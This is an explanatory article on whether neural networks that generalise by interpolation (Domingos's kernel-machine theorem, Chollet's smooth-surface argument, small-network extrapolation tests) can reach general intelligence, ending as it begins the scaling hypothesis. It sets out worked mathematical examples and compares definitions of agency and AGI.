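# Whether deep learning by interpolation can lead to general intelligence, and the dynamical-system alternatives

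## What kernels, interpolation and dynamical systems are

Deep learning is the method behind most current AI systems. Engineers build a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, and an automatic procedure tunes those values on examples until the network produces the right outputs. Researchers disagree about whether this can lead to general intelligence, meaning roughly the ability to learn or perform the range of tasks that humans can. Some critics argue that a trained network only interpolates, meaning that it answers a new input by weighing that input's similarity to its training examples. They expect it to do well on inputs close to many of those examples and fail on problems unlike them, however large it grows. Other critics argue that agency, the capacity to act toward goals, requires a system to have ongoing dynamics of its own, which a mapping from inputs to outputs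 lacks. They expect such networks to remain tools until someone builds them differently. A third group thinks present methods are enough once people scale them up and run the models in loops, and expects the remaining failures to shrink as computation grows. Much of the disagreement depends on a few technical terms that the groups use in more than one way.

### Neural networks and gradient descent

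An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, subtracts a threshold and passes the total through a simple function. One common function outputs zero for a negative total and leaves a positive one unchanged. A single neuron of this kind can only divide its inputs along a flat boundary. *Complexity of Machine Learning*, a textbook chapter, gives the classic example of a task this neuron can't do, which is to fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. No straight line separates the "on" cases from the "off" cases, but a network with a hidden layer of two neurons between input and output can do the task. With enough neurons, a network can approximate functions of any complexity.

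François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* includes a network that classifies handwritten digits. The input is 784 pixel values, the hidden layer has 512 neurons, and each of the ten output neurons gives the score for one digit. Even this small network has about 407,000 weights and thresholds.

The designer picks a loss, a formula for how wrong the network's answer is on a training example, and gradient descent adjusts the weights step by step to lower it. A simple example is a model with one weight, prediction = w × x, and one training example in which x is 2 and the right answer is 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is −16, so raising w reduces the error. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times a small step size, say 0.05, which moves w to 1.8 and the error to 5.76. The next step moves w to 2.28,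 and further steps bring it closer to 3. In the digit network, the gradient is a list of 407,000 such slopes, and each update changes every weight at once. After training, the weights ordinarily stay fixed for every later input.

### Kernel machines

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning* (2009), a survey of the field, describes kernel methods as algorithms that build their predictions out of such scores. A kernel machine does this by keeping its training examples x₁, x₂ and so on, and giving each a weight. In the form that the blog post *Every Model is Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) sets out, leaving aside an optional final curve, the prediction is

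prediction(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b

where the a's are the learned weights of the examples and b is a constant. A new input very like example 1 draws mostly on a₁, and an input unlike everything in the training set draws on almost nothing.

A worked case makes the behaviour plain. Suppose the task is to learn y = x² from three examples, at x = −1, 0 and 1, where the right answers are 1, 0 and 1. For the kernel take exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which is the Gaussian kernel as *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025) defines it, with its width set to 1. Two identical inputs score 1, inputs one unit apart score 0.61, and inputs two units apart score 0.14. Setting b to zero and requiring the curve to pass through all three examples gives three equations:

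a₁ + 0.61a₂ + 0.14a₃ = 1

0.61a₁ + a₂ + 0.61a₃ = 0

0.14a₁ + 0.61a₂ + a₃ = 1

The solution is about 2.50, −3.04 and 2.50. At x = 0.5 the three examples contribute 0.81, −2.68 and 2.21, for a prediction of 0.34, which is slightly above the true value of 0.25. At x = 3 the nearest example is two units away, so every similarity is small, and the prediction is 0.31 when the true value is 9. At x = 5 the prediction is below 0.001, and the true value is 25.

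More data reduces the small error at 0.5 much faster than the large one at 3. Two extra examples at −0.5 and 0.5 remove the error at 0.5 entirely, since the curve now has to pass through that point, but they raise the prediction at 3 only to 0.94. With a different kernel, K(x, x′) = (1 + xx′)², the original three examples get weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.5, and the sum is exactly x² everywhere, including 9 at x = 3. The collapse far from the data therefore comes from the Gaussian kernel, whose similarity fades with distance. How well a kernel machine generalises depends on how well its measure of similarity fits the problem, and here a person chose the second kernel knowing the answer.

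*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) proves that a neural network trained in small enough steps can be rewritten as roughly a kernel machine, with a kernel that depends on the course of training. The match is stricter for a very wide network that is suitably initialised and trained in small steps on squared error. *Neural Tangent Kernels* (Sutherland, 2024) shows that such a network behaves like a kernel machine whose kernel the architecture fixes in advance. Networks in ordinary use depart from that case because their internal representations change as they learn.

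### Three meanings of interpolation

In statistics, interpolation can mean that a model fits its training data exactly. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) uses the word this way, even when the data are noisy. The x² machine interpolates in this sense because its curve passes through all three examples, regardless of whether the next input is 0.5 or 3. An exact fit doesn't show how well the model will do on new inputs. An exercise in *Deep Learning with Python* demonstrates this by shuffling the labels on handwritten digits, so that no relation between image and label remains. The network's training loss still falls, but its performance on new digits does not improve at all.

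In the geometric sense, a prediction is interpolation if the new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs, and extrapolation if it lies outside. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. In a plane it is the area inside a rubber band stretched round the points, and for −1, 0 and 1 on a line it is the interval from −1 to 1. Predicting at 0.5 is therefore interpolation and predicting at 3 is extrapolation, which matches how the machine performed. The match does not carry over to data such as images. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that above about 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull. However, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) finds that most test points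 do fall inside it in the low-dimensional space that a network's last hidden layer occupies.

Chollet's claim that deep learning interpolates refers to yet another kind of interpolation, along a surface that the data lie on. His digit network takes images of 784 pixels, each with 256 possible values, so there are 256 to the power of 784 possible images, and hardly any of them look like digits. The images that do look like digits form a connected surface, or manifold, along which one digit can change smoothly into another through readable shapes. Averaging the pixels of two digits, by contrast, usually gives a smudge that isn't a digit. In his account, a trained network approximates this surface and handles a new image by its position among neighbours there. This requires training data dense enough to cover the surface, and it produces what he calls local generalisation, which is competence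 on inputs close to the training data.

Bending the number line in the x² example into a parabola shows how the hull differs from the surface. The input 0.5 becomes the point (0.5, 0.25), and the three training inputs become (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), whose hull is a triangle. The new point lies outside the triangle, just below the edge from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but it is still between two neighbours along the curve. The same prediction is therefore extrapolation by the hull test and interpolation on the surface, which here is the curve. A proof that networks work outside the convex hull of their data therefore does not refute Chollet's charge, and neither does a demonstration that they fit their training data exactly.

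### Dynamical systems, feedforward networks and recurrence

A dynamical system is a state together with a rule for how the state changes over time. For a pendulum with friction, the state is two numbers, the angle of the rod and how fast it is swinging, and the rule comes from gravity and drag. The rule and these two numbers determine all the pendulum's future motion, regardless of how it reached that state. After a push, it swings for a while and then hangs still. Hanging still is an attractor, which is a state or set of states that the system approaches from a range of starting points and returns to after a small push. Balancing exactly upright is also a state of rest, but it is not an attractor because the slightest touch sends the rod away from it.

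Training a neural network by gradient descent also fits the definition of a dynamical system. The state is the current weights, the rule is the update, and a minimum of the loss can act as an attractor. The critics who ask for dynamics are referring to the trained network, whose weights no longer change.

In a feedforward network, signals pass from input to output through a fixed number of layers with no loop. The same input always produces the same output, and nothing carries over to the next one. A recurrent network feeds its own earlier activity back in:

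new state = f(old state, new input)

With feedback, two identical inputs in a row can produce different outputs, because the first changes the state that the second meets. *Complexity of Machine Learning* calls this effect "a trailing memory". How long the memory lasts depends on the weights. The chapter analyses a large network with random connections and no outside input, and finds that its behaviour depends on the spectral radius, a number that measures how strongly the connections amplify activity on each round. Below 1, activity dies out from any starting point, so silence is the attractor even though the network is recurrent. Above 1, activity grows until the neurons' response curves limit it, and the network then sustains its own activity, which is chaotic in simulations.

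### How a transformer produces text

Large language models use an architecture called the transformer and generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention lets each position draw information from the positions before it, in proportions that depend on the content, and a small feedforward network then transforms the result. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each pass is feedforward, with a fixed number of layers and no loop. But a hundred-token answer takes a hundred passes with the same weights, and each pass's input includes the tokens generated by earlier passes.

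Developers make heavy use of this outer loop. A model can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, and read it back before answering. A harness, the software that feeds a model observations and carries out its actions, can keep notes or reasoning from one move to the next. The choice of what to keep can greatly affect performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score on two-dimensional puzzle games when the harness retained its reasoning between steps and condensed the history when it grew long. The model solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

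### Two senses of agency

In the behavioural sense, an agent is anything that chooses actions that achieve goals over time in a changing environment. An observer can test this from outside by changing the environment and checking whether the system still achieves its goals. A language model playing an unfamiliar game is an agent in this sense to the degree that it succeeds. Meeting this definition implies nothing about what the system is made of or where its goals came from.

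In the organisational sense, an agent is a system that produces and maintains itself, and so has goals of its own. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, compare a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell, all of which can show stable or recurring behaviour. They reject the idea that returning to a preferred state is enough for agency, since an observer can find a preferred state almost anywhere. The pendulum would meet that condition, though few people would say it aims to hang still. They distinguish the cases by where the standard of success comes from. A thermostat gets its function from a user or designer, whereas a cell's parts maintain the organisation that produces them, and the cell falls apart if they fail. *A Matter of Time* also requires an agent to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures. It treats an internal origin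 of purpose as one diagnostic among several, which cannot by itself separate every organism from every possible machine.

Chollet also contrasts agents with thermostats, but for a different reason. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he classes a thermostat, a list-sorting program and a trained neural network as automatons because each runs a fixed routine and fails in situations the routine doesn't cover, whereas an intelligent agent adapts on the spot. This is a demanding version of the behavioural sense. A network that could handle real novelty would meet Chollet's objection but not the organisational one.

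### Two definitions of general intelligence

Some definitions of general intelligence are based on what a system can do. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." They adapt psychologists' tests of human abilities, such as reading and writing or mental speed, and combine the results into a score from 0% to 100%. The definition does not depend on how the system acquired its abilities. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not very general, so it is an odd standard for generality. The paper favors measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

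That preference is close to an older proposal in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019). Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the tasks differ from that practice. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence on this view, because a developer with unlimited data or built-in knowledge can make a system reach any level of skill. His formal scheme therefore separates the learner from what it produces. A training procedure that generates game-playing networks is an "intelligent system", and the frozen network it produces for one game is a "skill program". In this scheme, the program's score at that game doesn't measure the learner's intelligence.

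The choice between the two families of definition can determine whether a system counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition it considers, only one based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on skill-acquisition efficiency or psychological test batteries did not, and the batteries revealed large gaps, such as weak long-term memory storage. One author did the scoring, but the definitions measure different quantities however the systems are scored, so measuring one quantity better will not settle a dispute about another.

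Learning efficiency can be measured. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark on which OpenAI tried its two settings, a collection of games that come without instructions. The benchmark counts the actions a player needs on first exposure, including those spent working out the rules, and compares the count with a human baseline. The score for a level is the square of the baseline divided by the player's count, so an AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which found that the model used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels when its harness preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It did not call the model AGI, because the games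 have fixed rules and definite goals, which the wider world does not. The result also makes Chollet's division between learner and product harder to maintain, because the model picked up the games' rules during play while its weights stayed frozen.

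## The case that trained networks only interpolate

In 2020, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos made the most precise version of the argument that networks only interpolate. His theorem in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* applies to any architecture whose output changes smoothly with its weights. According to the theorem, a deep network responds to a new input by comparing it with its training examples, much as the x² machine compared 3 with −1, 0 and 1. Chollet reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem, by considering what kind of function a network can learn, so his argument could hold even if Domingos's failed.

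### The theorem, step by step

Let y(x) be the model's output on an input x. It also depends on the model's weights, w₁, w₂ and so on. Training example i has an input xᵢ and a right answer, and yᵢ is the model's current output on xᵢ. The total loss L is the sum of the losses on each example.

The proof begins with the training rule. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in jumps, and Domingos lets the size of the jumps shrink toward zero until they merge into a smooth path, which mathematicians call a gradient flow. With t for training time, each weight wⱼ then moves at the speed

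dwⱼ/dt = −∂L/∂wⱼ

where ∂L/∂wⱼ is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight.

As the weights move, so does the output on any input x, including an x that is not in the training set. By the chain rule of calculus, its speed is a sum over all the weights. Each term multiplies how strongly the output responds to a weight by how fast that weight is moving:

dy(x)/dt = Σⱼ (∂y(x)/∂wⱼ) × (dwⱼ/dt) = −Σⱼ (∂y(x)/∂wⱼ) × (∂L/∂wⱼ)

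The loss depends on the weights only through the model's outputs on the training examples. Its slope therefore splits into one term per example:

∂L/∂wⱼ = Σᵢ L′ᵢ × (∂yᵢ/∂wⱼ)

Here L′ᵢ is the rate at which the loss on example i changes with the model's output on that example. For squared error, it is twice the difference between the output and the right answer, so it is zero when the model already gets the example right.

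Substituting this into the previous line and grouping the terms by example gives

dy(x)/dt = −Σᵢ L′ᵢ × Kₜ(x, xᵢ)

Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂y(x)/∂wⱼ) × (∂yᵢ/∂wⱼ)

Kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t. For each weight, it multiplies the slope of the output at x with respect to that weight by the corresponding slope at xᵢ, then adds up the products. The total is large when the same changes to the weights would raise both outputs, and negative when changes that raise one would lower the other. At each moment, then, a training example changes the output on x in proportion to its remaining error and its similarity to x, as measured by Kₜ.

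Adding up these pulls over the whole of training gives the final output:

y_final(x) = y_start(x) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ × Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

The last step is a matter of notation. Domingos defines the path kernel K(x, xᵢ) as the integral of the tangent kernel over training, then multiplies and divides each term by it. The result has the form of a kernel machine:

y_final(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

The coefficient aᵢ is the average of −L′ᵢ over training, weighted by the tangent kernel. The last term, b, is the untrained network's output on x. Domingos acknowledges that aᵢ and b vary with x, whereas an ordinary kernel machine has fixed coefficients. Critics of the theorem emphasize this difference.

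The earlier one-weight model, prediction = w × x, illustrates the formula. Its weight starts at 1, and its only training example pairs 2 with 6. The slope of the output with respect to w is x, so the tangent kernel between a new input of 5 and the training input of 2 is 5 × 2 = 10. Before training, the output at 5 is 5, which is b. At the first step L′ is 2 × (2 − 6) = −8, and with a step size of 0.05 the output at 5 rises by 0.05 × 8 × 10 = 4. The error on the training example shrinks with each step, so the second step adds 2.4 and the third 1.44. The increases eventually total 10, so the final output is 15, the same as w = 3 gives.

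In that model the kernel never changes. It does change in a model with two weights in a chain, prediction = u × v × x. The slopes with respect to u and v are v × x and u × x, so the tangent kernel between x and x′ is (u² + v²) × x × x′. If both weights start at 1, the kernel starts at 2xx′. Once training has brought u × v to 3, with the two weights still equal, the kernel is 6xx′, so every similarity score has tripled. Because the kernel can change during training, Domingos has to sum it along the whole training path instead of using a single fixed kernel.

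Little in the proof is specific to neural networks. A penalty on large weights, which engineers often add to the loss, changes only b. Stochastic gradient descent uses a random batch of examples at each step, so the sum for that step includes only those examples. Domingos considers the assumption of small steps a good approximation in practice, since training tends to diverge when the steps are large. He leaves open whether the result extends to larger steps and to other variants of gradient descent.

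### What Domingos concluded

A trained network, unlike an ordinary kernel machine, runs without its training examples, because their contributions are already in its weights. Each step of training adds to the weights a multiple of the gradients at the training examples, so the final weights are the starting weights plus a contribution from each example. Domingos calls this a superposition of the training examples. Running the network on a new input amounts to comparing the input with all of them at once, and the computation required doesn't grow with the number of examples. He welcomed this result because it gives a definite meaning to the weights of a deep network, which are hard to interpret, and because it frees kernel methods from having to compute and store the similarity of every pair of training examples.

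Domingos also used the theorem to explain why deep networks, like kernel methods in high-dimensional spaces, have the known weakness that their performance can fall quickly as an input moves away from the nearest training example. He cited experiments in which networks and kernel machines performed more alike than expected from their formulas, and others in which networks that generalised well still seemed to memorise whole training examples and replay them. The formula also implies that if the tangent kernel between an input x and every training example is zero throughout training, the sum is zero and the output on x stays exactly what it was before training.

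But an input can look very unlike the training data and still have high kernel values. Domingos gives the example of a sine wave, whose peaks can be arbitrarily far apart on the number line but close together in the space of gradients. The brittleness he predicts therefore depends on distance in gradient space, which nobody can judge by looking at the inputs.

Domingos's most provocative conclusion is that deep networks do not discover new representations. Researchers commonly attribute the success of deep learning to its ability to discover useful features of the data, such as edges and then object parts in images. Domingos rejects this explanation in his lecture slides on *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*: "They're just kernel machines with a particular kernel." The features in his formula are the gradients of a function that the designer chose before training, and he argues that gradient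 descent only selects among them. If he is right, discovering new representations requires another method. His candidates include structure mapping, which models how people draw analogies, and systems that invent new predicates for logical rules. However, the gradients change as the weights change, as the u × v model shows, and one could reasonably call that representation learning.

Under the theorem, the kernel also depends heavily on the network's architecture. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, yields a kernel that is insensitive to where an object appears. A transformer yields a kernel with selective attention built in. By choosing an architecture, the designer partly decides which inputs will count as similar, just as choosing (1 + xx′)² decided it in the x² example.

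### Einstein and the abstract kernel

Machine Learning Times' *Gradient Descent Models Are Kernel Machines (Deep Learning)* (2021), a reprint of a February 2021 blog post by the physicist Steve Hsu, explains the kernel intuitively as treating two inputs as similar if they have similar effects on the weights during training. Hsu concluded that a network is unlikely to do well on an example that differs strongly, by this measure, from everything in its training set, unless the process that generates the data imposes some regularity. He added that knowing how complex that process is makes it possible to bound the amount of training data needed.

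In a note about AGI at the end of the original post, Hsu did not draw the critics' conclusion. He argued that a large network can contain layers of abstraction, which allow its kernel to measure abstract similarities. At that level, even Einstein's theory of relativity might count as "similar" to mathematical examples that Einstein already knew.

If relativity counts as interpolation, then any discovery might too, and saying that a network only interpolates no longer identifies a limit on what it can do. To keep the charge meaningful, a critic has to measure the kernel, say in advance which inputs lie far from the training data, and then show that networks fail on those inputs.

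### Tests on small networks

Such measurements are feasible for small networks. In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) first rewrote the theorem for training in separate steps of ordinary size. This adds an error term on the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. Their first experiment took 10,000 steps of 0.01, for which that sum is 1, so the theory alone doesn't guarantee a close match.

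In that experiment, a network with 151 adjustable values learned to separate points on a circle of radius 1 from points inside a disc of radius 0.5. It classified all the training points correctly and drew its boundary at a radius of about 0.75, halfway between the two classes. The training points that the tangent kernel rated most similar to a given input were much the same as its nearest neighbours by ordinary distance. A linear classifier given the network's gradients also separated the classes perfectly, but this adds little, because the paper's algebra shows that it had to happen. When a network's last layer is linear, some weighted sum of its gradients equals its output, so if the network separates the classes, a linear classifier can also separate them using the gradients.

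A harder test uses a problem from an old debate about perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. A network is given the outline of a connected shape and has to fill in the inside. A simple, exact method is to move along each row of pixels from left to right and count how many times the path crosses the outline. A pixel is inside the shape when the count is odd. A deep network with the right weights can carry out this method, but gradient descent may find weights that work only on shapes like those in the training set.

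Courtois and colleagues generated 10,000 images of irregular shapes for training and 1,000 for testing. They used a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image through several scales and then rebuilds it at full size. They scored each answer by dividing the area shared by the network's shape and the correct one by the total area the two cover. The U-Net scored 99.80%, and it filled in some unseen shapes that could confuse a human observer. But it scored only 51% on a still more intricate shape. The counting method would have handled that shape as easily as the rest, so the U-Net must have learned something else.

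The result illustrates how a near-perfect test score can hide a failure to learn the underlying rule. It supports Domingos's explanation of the failure less well. The 51% comes from a single example, and the U-Net was too large for the researchers to compute its tangent kernel, so they couldn't check whether the intricate shape was far from the training shapes by that measure.

Courtois and colleagues had more control over a one-dimensional version of the task. The input is a row of 128 positions with marks at an even number of them, and the network must fill in the stretches between paired marks. They designed by hand an architecture that can solve this exactly. It relies on the expression max(0, u − v) + max(0, v − u), which equals 1 when exactly one of two binary values u and v is 1, and 0 otherwise. Layers that repeat this calculation can determine whether a count is odd or even.

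Whether training found the solution depended on small details of the design:

| Version of the hand-designed network | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Width of 8 or more | Found an exact solution for any number of marks |
| Width below 8 (a width of 2 is enough in principle) | Never found it, unless the weights started very close to the right values |
| One filter made larger | Never found it at any width |
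| Many extra layers | Found an approximation, with an error of about 0.0001 on rows with 4 marks and 0.01 on rows with 20 |

The authors read these results as support for Domingos, since the network learned the rule only under heavy guidance. But one network trained on rows with 10 marks had an error of about one in ten million on rows with 20. This network also learned from examples by gradient descent, and its rule stayed correct well beyond its training data. So the kernel formula does not rule out learning an algorithm, though it does not guarantee that training will find one.

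The smallest version had 64 positions and two marks, and the network had to decide whether the middle position lay between the marks. After training on 1,024 examples, it answered correctly on all 2,016 possible inputs. Ordinary distance between inputs does not predict the answer in this task, because two inputs equally far from a third can require different answers. The tangent kernel had adapted to the problem and was highest for pairs of inputs that shared exactly one mark. With more than two marks, plain gradient descent lost this precision outside the training set. Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, restored it. But the theorem did not yet cover Adam, so it did not apply to these successful runs.

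### Momentum, Adam and a measure of failure

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the theorem to the optimisers that engineers use, at learning rates above zero. Training in random batches changes the weights slightly differently in each run, so the paper's formulas describe the average output over many possible runs. For stochastic gradient descent, the average has the same form as Domingos's sum, with an error proportional to the learning rate.

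Each optimiser changes the weighting differently. Momentum carries part of every past step into the current one, so a training example's influence at time s persists at a later time t, reduced by the factor e^(−μ(t−s)). Here μ = (1 − β)/η, where η is the learning rate and β is the share of the past that the optimiser retains. The kernel therefore compares the gradient at the new input at time t with the gradient at the training example at the earlier time s. RMSprop, another common optimiser, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so weights with large, fluctuating gradients count for less in the similarity score. Adam combines the two mechanisms, but its formula has a looser guarantee because the error is proportional to the square root of the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the square root is 0.01, which is a hundred times as large.

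The proofs assume that the network is smooth. Networks built from ReLU, the common function that turns negative inputs into zero, are smooth only in patches, and the paper leaves the full case to future work. The formula also describes the average training run, so any single trained network may differ from it. Even so, the extension answers the easy objection that Domingos's theorem described a kind of training nobody uses.

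Guo and colleagues also prove that, with squared-error loss, the error left after training ends up close to the kernel's null space as the learning rate goes to zero. The null space contains the patterns of error that the kernel maps to zero. Training stops when no small change to the weights would reduce the loss, so the remaining error must be of a kind that no small change could reduce. The theorem concerns new inputs from the same source as the training data.

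They propose a separate measure, the rank gap, for inputs from elsewhere. The rank of a set of gradients is the number of independent directions among them. If adding the gradients at the test inputs to the set of training gradients raises its rank, the network's answers on the test inputs depend on directions in weight space along which training never moved the weights.

They demonstrate it on a network with six neurons that has to learn the line y = 2x + 1 from 100 inputs between 0 and 1.98. Each neuron outputs zero until x passes its threshold and rises linearly after that. When all six thresholds start at 1, every neuron is active on part of the training data, there is no rank gap, and the test error falls steadily. In a second run, they start one threshold at 2, just beyond the last training input. That neuron is never active during training, so its gradients are all zero and gradient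 descent doesn't change it. For any x above 2, it becomes active and adds an arbitrary amount to the output that depends on its random starting weight. The rank gap persists throughout training, and the test error stays higher than in the first run.

The psychologist Gary Marcus described a similar failure two decades earlier in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). Networks that learn to copy binary numbers from examples that all end in 0 fail to copy the last digit of a number that ends in 1, although a person would see the rule at once. An input that is always zero sends no signal to the weights attached to it, so training does not change them, just as it does not change the sixth neuron.

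Guo and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and plotted the gradients for all ten digits. The gradients formed clean clusters only for the five digits in the training set. The researchers also showed printed digits to a network trained on handwritten ones. It recognised 0 to 5 and 8 fairly well and the others poorly, and it was more accurate for digits whose printed and handwritten versions had higher kernel similarity scores. Printed letters such as M and V had low similarity to every digit.

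These tests come closer than the U-Net experiment to what a critic of deep learning needs, because they measure the kernel and the failure together. But they are very small, with ten images per class in the similarity comparisons. It is also unclear whether the rank gap would work on a large network. A network with far more weights than training examples usually has an independent gradient at almost any new input, including ordinary test images that it classifies correctly, so simply counting directions would show a gap nearly everywhere. A useful test would have to measure how much of a new gradient falls outside the explored directions and how much that affects the answer.

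Other results from the same experiments fit poorly with Domingos's doubts about representation learning. The network learned a measure of similarity suited to the task, even if it then used that measure to combine examples. At the start of training on handwritten digits, the kernel's similarity scores bore little relation to which digit an image showed. By the end, images of the same digit scored high with one another and close to zero with the rest, and the same pattern appeared for photographs of objects. In the circle task, a point's nearest neighbours by the kernel were mostly of its own class after training, although its nearest neighbours by ordinary distance were a mixture.

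### Chollet's argument from smooth surfaces

In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes a trained network as a large curve that an engineer has fitted to data and then frozen. Such a curve can store information and give it back, including points between the stored ones, but it cannot adapt. He therefore calls a language model a database that interpolates, and says it holds small programs as well as facts. A request to explain list sorting in the style of a pirate retrieves some knowledge about sorting, and then a stored program for changing style. On his account a prompt works like an address, so a slight change of wording can retrieve a slightly different program, which would explain why small changes can matter so much.

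Chollet argues that the database is limited because every layer of the network is a continuous transformation. Such transformations suit perception, where a small change in a picture rarely changes what it shows, but they are poorly suited to step-by-step logic such as arithmetic, where adding 1 to 4,998 changes one digit and adding 1 to 4,999 changes all four. He reports that a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums becomes very accurate but still makes occasional mistakes, because it estimates answers from nearby examples instead of learning the exact procedure. He puts the accuracy of large language models at about 70% when they add numbers without running code. He also says that a network trained, with great effort, to sort lists of five numbers needs retraining for lists of ten, whereas a few lines of Python can sort a list of any length.

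His evidence from language models consists of familiar puzzles with small alterations. For some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the well-known trick question has one kilo of each. In another puzzle, Alice has a given number of brothers and sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. Models tended to answer correctly when the numbers matched those in online versions of the puzzle, and wrongly when they didn't.

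Examples like these go out of date quickly. Chollet writes that developers employ thousands of people to find failures and supply better answers, which fixes the known cases but not the weakness behind them. His position is therefore harder to test with published puzzles, since a model may answer correctly either because it learned the rule or because developers patched that case. New variations are the fairer test, and if Chollet is right, models of any size will keep failing on them.

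He contrasts local generalisation with what he calls extreme generalisation, the ability to handle situations unlike any encountered before with little or no new data. His example is landing a rocket on the moon. A network trained on examples would need thousands or millions of trial launches densely covering the possible conditions, while engineers work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts.

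Chollet believes that the world's variety comes from a fairly small number of elements that recombine endlessly, like the beads in a kaleidoscope. An intelligent system has to extract these elements from experience and then recombine them on the spot to model a new situation. He grants that deep learning extracts them reasonably well, though with far more data than a person needs, but he denies that a frozen network can recombine them.

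This division is based on two kinds of abstraction. One groups things by similarity, as when a person who has seen many beetles recognises a new one by its resemblance to a few typical forms. The other groups things by exact structure, as when a programmer replaces two functions that contain the same steps with a single general one. Exact matching can work from as few as two examples and underlies planning and reasoning. Chollet thinks deep learning handles the first kind very well and has "basically no ability" to generate the second. His remedy is program synthesis, in which a search assembles short programs until one fits the examples. The search quickly becomes unmanageable as programs grow longer, so he would use deep learning to guide it, much as a programmer uses intuition to rule out most approaches before writing any code.

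The odd-and-even network that Courtois and colleagues trained is a counterexample to the strongest version of the smoothness argument. Its layers were all continuous, yet it learned from examples to compute a discrete rule almost perfectly. Chollet allows for such cases, granting that one can embed discrete programs in a continuous surface to some extent, just as a polynomial with enough terms can pass through any set of points. His claim is therefore about what training is likely to find with a realistic amount of data, and the network's failures after minor changes to its design support that claim.

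Chollet also limits this criticism to networks that answer from fixed knowledge. Some newer systems search through many lines of reasoning during a test, or adjust their own weights to fit the problem. Chollet calls this test-time adaptation and says classic deep learning lacked it. He saw signs of genuine fluid intelligence in the results of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from December 2024, on his ARC puzzles, though he objected to the enormous cost of each answer. A reasoning model still gets its abilities from gradient descent, so his concession means that a smooth, frozen network can be the main component of a system that does more than interpolate.

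### The argument as premises

Laid out in order, the case against deep learning combines results of very different kinds.

1. Mathematical: if a smooth model learns by gradient descent in very small steps, its output on any input equals its untrained output plus a sum of pulls from the training examples. The strength of each pull depends on that example's error and its tangent kernel with the input.
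2. Mathematical: the same form holds for the average output under random batches, momentum, RMSprop and Adam, with an error that shrinks as the learning rate falls.
3. Mathematical: under the conditions of premise 1, if an input's tangent kernel with every training example is zero throughout training, the network's output on it never changes.
4. Empirical: problems that call for new ideas have low or misleading kernel values with all the training examples. The evidence comes from small networks, and Hsu's remark about relativity gives a reason to doubt it for large ones.
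5. Empirical: training usually finds an approximation that works near the data, even where an exact rule exists and the network could express it. Chollet's argument starts here and needs none of the earlier premises.
6. Empirical: search, chains of thought and other additions at the time of use do not make up for this. Chollet has given up at least part of this premise.
7. Definitional: general intelligence requires success on problems unlike those in the training data.

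The conclusion is that deep learning cannot produce general intelligence by itself, at any scale. The theorem supplies only the first three premises. A defender of deep learning can accept these and still reject the conclusion by denying either both the fourth and fifth premises or the sixth.

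## The case that scaling the same methods is enough

When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, it was the largest neural network anyone had trained, by more than a factor of ten. Larger models were still performing better, although many researchers had expected the benefits of size to fade or reverse by then. In *The scaling hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen (2020) took this as evidence that researchers already had the main ingredient of general intelligence. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once engineers have an architecture that works at any size, they mainly need to train larger copies of it on more data. More sophisticated behaviour would then appear without anyone designing it, because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data.

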